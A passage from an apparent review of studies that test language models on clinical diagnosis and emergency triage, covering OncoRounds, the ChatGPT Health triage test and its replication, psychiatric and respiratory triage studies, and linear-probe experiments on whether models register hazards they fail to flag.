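These examples come from a selection of excerpts, so they cannot show how much of the fall the wording caused. Repeating the round with a prompt that explicitly invites further requests would help to measure its effect. The researchers suggest other causes, including the length of the conversation by that point and training on cases that supply all the facts, but they did not test those either.

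However, some models stopped early without any such prompt. In the first round of a case about a 78-year-old man in septic shock, Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed pneumonia and requested nothing. Its emergency treatment was reasonable, but a blood count would have revealed acute leukaemia.

### Early errors and changing answers

Braitsch and colleagues also examined whether models corrected a poor first diagnosis. In 630 attempts, each by one model at one case, the model gave a diagnosis in both the first and last rounds. The first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct in 323 of these, and the last was fully correct in 111 of those 323 (34.4%). The correction rate ranged from six of six for Claude Opus 4.5 to none of nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

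The researchers describe the failure to recover as anchoring, or holding on to a first impression despite later evidence. They write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but their figures give a ratio of about 1.3. Wrong or partly correct diagnoses stayed that way in 65.6% of cases, while 151 of the 307 correct diagnoses, or 49.2%, stayed correct.

Even this ratio is weak evidence of anchoring, because the reference answer changes from round to round. For the woman with lymphoma, it changes from relapsed Hodgkin lymphoma to a B-cell lymphoma, so a model that suspected a B-cell lymphoma from the beginning could not get full marks for its first diagnosis. For the 71-year-old man, it changes from myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia, to leukaemia itself. Of the 29 models that got his first diagnosis right, 26 did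 not receive full marks at the end. Most had correctly changed their diagnosis to leukaemia but left out part of its detailed classification. The study counts these models as having deteriorated, although they did the opposite of anchoring.

In one clearer example, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B concentrated on a transplant patient's infections through all three rounds and never identified the bone marrow disease that had returned. But the overall recovery rate does not distinguish failures like this one from answers that were only less detailed than the reference.

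The stricter standard explains why fully correct diagnoses became rarer even though wrong ones fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. If a partly correct diagnosis counts as half, as it does in the overall score, the models scored 65.9% for diagnosis in the first round and 65.0% in the last. Nearly all of the seven-point fall in the overall score must therefore have come from treatment plans and alternative diagnoses. These also have to be more specific in the last round, because treatment depends on the genetic type of the disease. But a model that has not requested the genetic results cannot be specific, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether they fell because the task was harder or because information was missing.

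### Good reasoning from an incomplete file

Seventeen of the models produced a full written account of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 of these accounts on a ten-point scale adapted from one for trainee doctors' admission notes, and 91.1% scored at least 6, the threshold earlier researchers had proposed for high-quality reasoning. The study's results section reports that models with higher average grades tended to have higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.56, *p* = 0.02), although its abstract describes the grades as having "decorrelated from accuracy". Comparing the 91.1% with the average score of 56.3% doesn't show a gap between reasoning and accuracy, because the first figure is the share of accounts that reached a cutoff and the second is an average mark.

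The accounts show that a model can reason well from an incomplete file. The grader described Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning about the 71-year-old man as excellent and the missing chromosome analysis as a minor gap. The grading makes such results likely. The grader judged errors only against the information the model had at the time, and the list of errors left out incomplete investigation because other parts of the test measured it. The grader found errors of any kind in only 8.8% of the accounts. The abstract names stopping the search too early, anchoring and settling on a diagnosis too soon as the dominant failures, but so few recorded errors cannot account for most of the lost marks. A doctor who read one of these accounts to check the advice might also find nothing wrong, because the fault is that the model never requested a test.

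The marks depend on GPT-5 Mini's judgement, so the researchers compared its verdicts with Braitsch's on 1,007 items. The two gave the same mark for about 82%, and when they differed, GPT-5 Mini was more often the stricter. Agreement was 0.804 on a measure that penalises larger differences more heavily, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This agreement is substantial, but Braitsch wrote the cases, so it does not show that independent haematologists would have marked the answers the same way.

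GPT-5 Mini, the judge, was also one of the 32 models tested. It came tenth overall but had the highest treatment score, 70.7%, and the highest average in each of the first two rounds. It may be good at those parts, or it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Adding a second judge from a different developer could help show which explanation is right.

No physicians took the test, so it is unclear whether 68.1% is a poor score. The researchers compare the models' failures to those of inexperienced doctors, but they base this comparison on earlier research about doctors. A specialist who had to request one item at a time and match another specialist's full classification might lose many of the same marks.

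### Confidence when the history is sparse

OncoRounds covers rare diseases whose details only a specialist would know. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, examined a more common problem, headache. Their study, a preprint from Imperial College London, has not yet passed peer review. Its simulated consultations vary in how the patient communicates and how much of the history is present.

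Sivanathan and colleagues, whose headache patient appeared earlier, cite the OncoRounds results. Diagnostic accuracy was 97.5% when the history was complete. When the history was cut to 20% of the full information, the models recognised that they could not yet decide in only 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%. They also did not consider more possible diagnoses when they had less information, which a careful doctor would do.

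Committing to an answer with little information is sometimes reasonable. A nurse may know too little to diagnose a headache but enough to send the patient for a scan. The rise from 5.2% to 13.8% shows that the models rarely acknowledged missing information, but the harm depends on what they then advised. If a model given a sparse history failed to say that it could not decide, this would do little harm if it recommended emergency care, but could be fatal if it diagnosed a tension headache and sent the patient home.

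Further evidence of overconfidence comes from a test by McCoy and colleagues (2025), in which models had to revise a clinical judgement as new findings arrived. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, leading models did worse than senior physicians, were systematically overconfident and rarely answered that a finding changed nothing. This last error resembles the effect of a distractor, in that the model treats a fact as relevant just because it is new.

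A model's confidence can still help to predict some of its errors. Saenz and colleagues (2026) studied an autonomous primary care system with a confidence threshold. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the encounters that passed the threshold and 87.0% of those that did not. The threshold also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the truth. But the study included only patients with a single problem and a fairly definite diagnosis. It does not show whether the threshold would catch a confident error about a patient who had left out the decisive symptom.

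### When the history comes from the public

A simulated patient answers from a script or a file, whereas real people forget things, misunderstand questions and do not know which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the public, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants had to identify the condition and choose what to do in ten medical scenarios. Some had help from a language model, and the rest used a source of their choice.

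The models had enough medical knowledge to identify the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they worked directly from the written text. Participants who consulted the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the comparison group.

The gap of about 60 percentage points is between the models' answers, which scored higher, and the participants' answers. It therefore reflects more than how badly the models asked questions, because it also includes cases where a participant received the right suggestion and did not use it. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Sivanathan and colleagues add that the models often mentioned the correct condition without obtaining the missing detail or making sure that the condition was included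 in the final decision. Better questions would close only part of the gap, and a clearer final recommendation might close another part.

The models in Bean and colleagues' study, first posted in April 2025, are also old. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ all came out in the spring of 2024. OncoRounds tested models released between December 2024 and February 2026, and newer ones tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and overall score. Newer models might therefore ask more useful questions, but it would take an experiment with real users to show whether those users make better decisions as a result.

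### Reasoning from silence

Sivanathan and colleagues use the headache simulations and the experiment with the public to argue that language models are not ready to triage patients on their own. They say the models lack "reasoning from silence", their term for recognising that a symptom may be absent from the patient's account only because nobody asked about it. Eight of the 13 authors are affiliated with Atman Labs, and all of them declare no conflict of interest.

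They attribute the problem to training. A language model first learns to continue text in the most probable way and then learns to give answers that people prefer. According to the article, neither stage teaches the model to weigh the consequences of different errors, or that an unmentioned fact could be decisive. They therefore expect that greater scale alone will not solve the problem. They think the danger lies mainly in what a model leaves out, and cite a benchmark of 4,249 clinical management options in which omissions made up 76.6% of the errors.

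The article also criticises evaluations that exclude ambiguous patients. It calls for tests that withhold information on purpose, weight errors by the harm they cause, and use simulated patients that researchers have checked for realism. OncoRounds withholds information, but the file always contains an accurate answer to a valid request, and no patient plays down a symptom. It also does not weight errors by harm. In the diagnosis score, an answer can lose half a mark for omitting a detail, whether or not that detail would change the treatment.

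The explanation based on training is less convincing than the evidence that models often fail to ask. In the first round of OncoRounds, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 12.0 requests per case and Mistral Medium 3.1 averaged 2.6. Both first learned to predict text, so that training does not determine how much a model asks. Many developers now also train models by rewarding success at tasks. If a model can complete a task only by asking for a missing fact, this training could reward it for asking.

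The best reply to the article comes from a study it cites. As mentioned earlier, Breda and colleagues (2026) found that systematic interviews did better than user-guided ones. They also found that the interviewing system's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who worked from the same dialogue. A language model can therefore gather useful facts that a user might not volunteer, if its designers make it conduct a systematic interview.

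Sivanathan and colleagues respond that this is a policy added to the model, not something its training supplies. That distinction matters for predicting what an unmodified chatbot will do, but a patient benefits from a good question either way. Their more serious response is that Breda and colleagues studied everyday illness, and a system can be accurate about common complaints and still miss a rare emergency. Bleeds around the brain are so uncommon that a study of 13,917 people with everyday symptoms would probably contain too few to show whether the interview detects them.

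## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replication

Emergencies are rare among people with everyday symptoms, so researchers usually write their own cases to test whether a system recognises emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatGPT Health in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February. ChatGPT Health gives health advice to the public, including how soon to see a clinician, and no clinician checks the advice before the user reads it. OpenAI launched the service on 7 January 2026, and the researchers, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, began their test two days later.

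The triage test's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A team at Macquarie University later gave the same emergencies to other models. Under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the researchers worded the case and what form of answer they asked for.

### Sixty cases in sixteen variants

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gives only symptoms and history, and the other adds measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of these 60 cases, or vignettes, has 16 variants, which differ in whether the patient is Black or white, is a man or a woman, faces an obstacle such as a lack of transport, and passes on a misleading remark about the symptoms. The test produced 960 answers, each from a new conversation.

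Every answer had to include one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. Three of the authors, all physicians, set the correct level. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes, the clear cases, and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, the edge cases. The table shows the results for the clear cases.

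| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| B: within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The errors at the urgent end of the scale are more serious than those at the other end. ChatGPT Health told most of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor within weeks, and it told none of them to go to an emergency room. It rated every under-triaged emergency a C, so a patient who followed the advice might have waited up to two days.

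### Two patients behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. Measurements show slightly low oxygen, reduced airflow and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which the researchers interpret as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and slightly nauseated. Laboratory results show diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The researchers consider even mild ketoacidosis an emergency.

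The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the errors for each vignette.

| Vignette | Answers that were C instead of D |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

The 52% under-triage rate rests on only two conditions, because 16 variants of one vignette can't be counted as 16 different patients. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. A reviewer raised the small number of emergencies before publication, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The researchers then added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health gave the correct answer all 128 times. Including these answers lowers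 the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reports under-triage in more than half of the emergency cases. It adds that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly, but doesn't mention that the figure comes from two conditions.

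The researchers think ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger comes from how the illness may progress. In one explanation, it described the asthma patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it as a reason for emergency care because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health sent the diabetic patient to the emergency room in every variant without laboratory results, but in only 11 of the 16 variants with them, even though the results confirmed ketoacidosis. In some of the errors, it described the patient's normal potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) as reassuring, so these normal results may have acted as distractors. But this is only one patient, and the effect of adding measurements was not statistically significant across both emergencies.

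### A letter or free text

Ramaswamy and colleagues prompted ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. A reviewer recommended letting the system answer freely and sorting the answers into levels afterwards. The researchers kept the letters, arguing that they made the results reproducible and left less to interpretation, but acknowledged the restriction as a limitation.

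Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this choice matters. In their first study, they tested five models on 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. The models chose the correct triage level 63.6% of the time under the exam-style instructions and 70.1% of the time when they replied freely to ordinary patient messages.

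The largest effect came from an asthma case. The researchers kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer. The table shows how often each model correctly recommended emergency care.

| Model | Had to choose a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
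| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models recommended emergency care in free-text answers but usually chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a letter. A test that recorded only the letters would have marked them wrong on a case they handled correctly in free text.

The letters were only one cause. In a smaller comparison that required a letter every time, the same three models got the asthma case wrong all 15 times when it was a structured description and right all 15 times when it was a short patient message. The models' background instructions also differed between these conditions, so the wording of the case may not explain the whole difference.

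### The original cases in four formats

The second study used the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had published. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models one variant of each, in which the patient was a white man and there was no misleading remark or obstacle to care. They compared the original prompt with three alternatives. One kept the original wording but removed the exam-style instructions, so that the model could answer freely. Another rewrote the case as a patient might describe it, without adding or removing facts, and also allowed a free answer. The last used the same rewritten message but required a single-letter answer.

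Across all 60 vignettes, the format made little difference. Accuracy ranged from 78.7% when the models answered the rewritten message freely to 84.4% when they answered it with a letter. With the original prompt they scored 81.8%, and ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same variants in the original data. The format affected results on the four emergency vignettes far more. The table shows how often the models recommended going to the emergency room now. Two language models judged the free answers, and a range in the table means they disagreed.

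| Vignette | Original prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
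| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Free text therefore made the models look safer in the first study and more dangerous in the second. One reason is that the cases differ. In the first study, the patient with ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and had fruity-smelling breath, and the models recommended emergency care in every format. The original patient without laboratory results was only thirsty and slightly unwell. The first study's main comparison also removed both the background instructions and the requirement to answer with a letter at once, while the second study changed fewer things at a time.

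In explaining the difference between the two studies, Fraile Navarro and colleagues give most weight to the step in which a judge reduces a written answer to a letter. But both studies included this step, so it cannot be the whole explanation. It probably matters more when a case is less clear-cut, because the written advice is then harder to reduce to one level. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient, one judge counted one of six answers as emergency advice, and the other counted five of the same six. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural interaction "rescues" triage, but the researchers have withdrawn that claim.

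### Advice that depends on the next step

When the models answered freely about the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient, they typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis. They advised the patient to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) immediately, get care that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or checking was impossible. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. That recommendation was same-day care, which falls between C ("within 24–48 hours") and D ("now") on the scale, so the judges often scored it as C, which counts as under-triage. In the rewritten format, every answer that wasn't scored D was scored C.

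About 60% of all free answers to the rewritten messages gave conditional advice, in which the need for more urgent care depended on information that the model did not have. Of all the free answers, 37% included at least one question for the patient. On the emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers were conditional.

Whether such an answer endangers the patient depends on what happens next. A glucose reading is useful here because it could change where the patient should go. A patient who takes the reading and follows the instructions would reach hospital quickly, but one who notices only the advice to be seen that day might book an afternoon appointment. Bean and colleagues found that members of the public often failed to act on correct suggestions from a model. A test that ends after one answer cannot distinguish these outcomes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a longer test with scripted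 patient replies, but they have not yet run one.

A physician with emergency experience who co-authored the replication reviewed a sample of 23 answers without seeing the judges' scores and rated 20 as safe. Those 20 included two answers about the symptoms-only emergencies that recommended care within 24–48 hours. The physician also disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room immediately. This is one clinician's opinion, but the original study's standard is not fully independent either. The three physicians who set it agreed closely (0.90, where 1 is perfect), but they were also among the study's authors and worked from guidelines that one of them had collected.

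The experiment also cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring, because the models produced a new answer for each format. A model that would advise a glucose check in free text may choose the emergency room when it has to answer with one letter, which would make its recommendation more cautious even though its assessment of the case was the same.

### What the replication did not test

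Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. According to the original study's records, the service ran on a version of GPT-5 Mini. The replication did not test GPT-5 Mini, so some of its better results may come from stronger models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same four variants, one of which it under-triaged. But its correct answer to the symptoms-only asthma case in that comparison was its only correct answer across the 16 variants of that case. The full set of 64 answers better shows how ChatGPT Health responded to these two patients.

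The criticism is weakest for the errors on ketoacidosis with laboratory results. All six models in the replication recommended the emergency room for this patient in every format, while ChatGPT Health chose C in 5 of 16 answers. The explanations accompanying these errors also understated the urgency (one told the patient to "get medical assessment soon"), so the letter alone does not explain them.

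Whether the asthma answers were errors depends more on whose clinical standard is right. When the prompts included only symptoms, most answers in the replication also fell short of D, regardless of format. If the original standard is correct, ChatGPT Health and the newer models share a serious weakness. If the replication's physician is right, many of the 28 answers counted as asthma errors were reasonable advice, and the 52% figure loses most of its support.

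### Remarks by friends and relatives

In half of the variants, the patient passed on a misleading remark, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." Ramaswamy and colleagues call the effect of such remarks anchoring. In the edge cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 answers (13.3%) when the patient passed on a remark and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when the patient did not.

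The study reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds are the number of changed answers divided by the number of unchanged ones, and the raw counts give a smaller ratio:

(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The published ratio of 11.7 is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows some scenarios to be much easier to shift than others. The share of answers that changed rose from about 3% to 13%, so answers did not become 11.7 times as likely to change.

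The study's abstract describes the remarks as coming from family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but some were false alarms that exaggerated them. Only 21 of the 40 changed answers became less urgent. After a remark, 30 of the 32 changed answers stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was 13.4% with remarks and 17.9% without, which was not a significant difference. As with the distractors in MedQA-TD, the remarks had the most influence where the choice between answers was already close.

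The replication's second study left these remarks out, so it did not test the finding. A small check in the first study suggests that the effect varies between models and can occur in emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of each of the two symptoms-only emergencies, using the original prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the ketoacidosis patient in all 8 variants without a remark but in only 1 of 8 with one, and for the asthma patient in 5 of 8 without a remark and 2 of 8 with one. ChatGPT Health had sent the same ketoacidosis patient to the emergency room in all 16 variants. Each model in the check answered each variant only once. The models also had to choose a letter, so it is unclear whether a remark would change their free-text advice in the same way.

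None of the other differences between the variants had a significant effect, but the study was too small to show that patients received equal treatment. Its results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each written with and without measurements, making 14 vignettes. They ran each vignette in 16 variants, which produced 224 answers. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

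For a patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. These results did not make the patient any safer, so they were a distractor here. For another patient, who had not thought of a method, the banner appeared in 23 of 32 answers. The researchers conclude that the warnings were inverted, appearing more reliably when the danger was lower.

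The full counts are much stronger evidence that the banner was unpredictable than that it appeared less often when risk was higher. According to the supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers about patients with a method in mind (17%) and 25 of 128 about the others (20%). Nearly all of these answers were about the two patients just described, and four of the seven scenarios produced no banner in either version. Measurements also had no consistent effect, since they eliminated the banner for the first patient but increased it for the second from 7 of 16 answers to all 16.

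The replication did not test this result, because the banner is a feature of ChatGPT Health and Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models. Their criticism of the scoring also applies less here, since scoring this result only requires noting whether the banner appeared. The exam-style prompt might still have affected when the banner appeared.

### Tests on psychiatric and respiratory emergencies

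Later studies tested more than the two emergencies that produced the 52% figure. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases, a quarter of them emergencies. A language model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. For each case, the chatbots received all the relevant facts in one message and chose one of four urgency levels. Several authors work for Microsoft, which makes competing health assistants, although the UK AI Security Institute funded the simulations.

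The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended care within 24–48 hours. Their responses often acknowledged that the patient had deteriorated severely, but justified the delay by pointing out that the patient lacked a more familiar sign, such as active suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had given a similar justification for the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences.

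All 23 psychiatric errors came with high stated confidence, so an overseer who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed them all. The high confidence does little to distinguish the errors, though, because the chatbots reported it in 95.6% of all answers, or about 22 in every 23. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answers were correct, averaging 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. The gap disappeared once Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for differences between the cases.

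The chatbots avoided most misses partly by overestimating urgency. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overestimate the urgency of other cases more. They ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order but set different thresholds between levels, and misplaced thresholds caused much of their error. Independent clinicians also disagreed about these thresholds. On average, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

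The form of the answer had little effect on triage of the psychiatric emergencies, unlike the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the scale and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, under-triage was 3.8%. A single sentence may leave less room for the conditions that complicated the scoring in the Macquarie study. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. It under-triaged in 12.5% of its answers to emergency cases, all of them for cases without measurements.

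Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, avoided two of the problems in the ChatGPT Health test. They put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots in July 2026 and let them answer freely. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Their scale had five levels, including one for same-day care. If an answer gave conditional advice, they were to score the recommendation that applied to the symptoms in the question and ignore any that depended on unmentioned symptoms.

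Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are uncertain by at least a few percentage points because the published counts do not add up. ChatGPT-5.5 is reported to have answered 42 emergencies acceptably and under-triaged 4, which leaves 4 missing. An emergency cannot be over-triaged, and only 2 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers gave no clear recommendation, so at least 2 of the missing answers are unexplained.

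The three chatbots gave 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency. In 14 of them, they recommended same-day care, which the original four-level scale could not have recorded accurately. In the other 9, they advised a longer wait or no medical visit. Adding a same-day level to the scale therefore makes many of the errors look less severe, but it does not remove the dangerous ones.

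## Whether a model that misses a hazard has registered it

A model that tells a patient with an emergency to wait may not have registered the danger, or may have registered it and still given the wrong advice. To tell these failures apart, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers.

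### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each list contains 3,584 numbers. To build a probe for danger, a researcher runs the model on cases that physicians have already labelled dangerous or harmless and records the activations at one layer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then chooses a weight for each number:

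probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₅₈₄h₃₅₈₄ + b

The *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a constant. The researcher looks for weights that give dangerous cases high scores and harmless cases low ones, then scores cases not used to choose those weights. If the dangerous cases still score higher, that layer contains information that separates the two groups.

The probe does not change the model's answer. It is deliberately too simple to combine the numbers in complicated ways. A more powerful classifier might infer the danger itself from a record of the patient's words, so its success would reveal less about the model.

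### The 400-case experiment

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of this kind in medical triage and tried to use it to correct a model's mistakes. They used 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. Sanjay Basu, a physician, wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled every case. The hazards included anaphylaxis and overdoses, but also problems with taking prescribed medicine and, in 21 cases, with privacy.

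Qwen 2.5 7B answered in free text, and a program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe on the same model had an AUROC above 0.95 at every layer, with a high of 0.982 at layer 24 of 28. The researchers conclude that the model has near-perfect internal knowledge of the hazards but acts on less than half of it. They put this "knowledge-action gap" at 53 percentage points.

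### Four attempts to correct the misses

If the danger is already present in the activations, changing them might improve the answers. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this.

The researchers tested the concept-based method on another model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. For each case, they adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with its hazard type. The best setting for these concepts was off, although one would expect turning them up to help. Turning off random concepts corrected even more misses, so the improvement probably came from disturbing the model in general.

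A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. The researchers trained one on Qwen's activations and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held the top 20 at levels typical of correct detections while the model wrote its answer. This had no effect, but neither did altering random features, so the intervention may have been too weak to be a useful test. The researchers acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might work better.

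The other two methods, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", are nearly the same. Each takes the average activations for the hazards Qwen caught, subtracts the average for those it missed, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes. They differ mainly in how strongly they do this and at which layer, though the layers are neighbouring.

| Change | Model | Misses corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
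|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features raised | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The separator vector did best and would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144. At strength 1 it corrected five misses and turned five detections into misses, while a random change of the same strength did seven of each. At strength 5 it clearly did better than a random change, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could make that comparison at strength 10. They also calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and do not describe a separate set of test cases. They do not report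 how many harmless cases the altered model flagged, which matters because a change that made Qwen recommend a doctor more often for everyone would also correct misses.

None of these methods pushed the model along the exact direction the probe used to find hazards. The separator vector was only moderately aligned with the difference between hazardous and harmless cases (0.50, where 1 means the same direction). The experiment therefore shows that some simple corrections fail or achieve little, but not that the probe's signal is useless for correcting answers.

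### The 53-point gap

The gap is the probe's AUROC, 98.2%, minus the sensitivity of the model's answers, 45.1%, but sensitivity depends on a cutoff and AUROC does not. A model could rank every dangerous case above every harmless one, for an AUROC of 100%, and still flag only 45% of the dangerous cases because its cutoff was too high. The resulting 55-point gap would come entirely from the cutoff.

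Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. At a fixed cutoff, the probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly (96%), while the model answered 281 correctly (70%), a gap of 26 points.

Even this difference comes partly from the program that scored the answers. It counted "call your doctor" as a detection but missed advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105 of 144, and the published gap shrank from 53 to 25 points. The correction experiments used the original list, so at least 40 of the 79 "misses" they tried to correct count as detections under the better list. Some of the corrections may therefore be only changes in wording.

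The probe also had more information than the model about what these physicians counted as a hazard, including breaches of privacy. It learned from hundreds of labelled examples, whereas the model received only a short general instruction.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made a more direct comparison, using logic problems instead of medical cases. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" to all 1,200 problems, half of which required a "no". A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964, which looks like a great deal of hidden knowledge. But before a model writes a word, it gives every possible word a score, and the researchers could use those scores directly:

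margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, which it always was. But the margin tended to be higher when "yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden had therefore reached the model's output, but a badly placed threshold kept it out of the answers. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, about the size of the one Basu and colleagues probed, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

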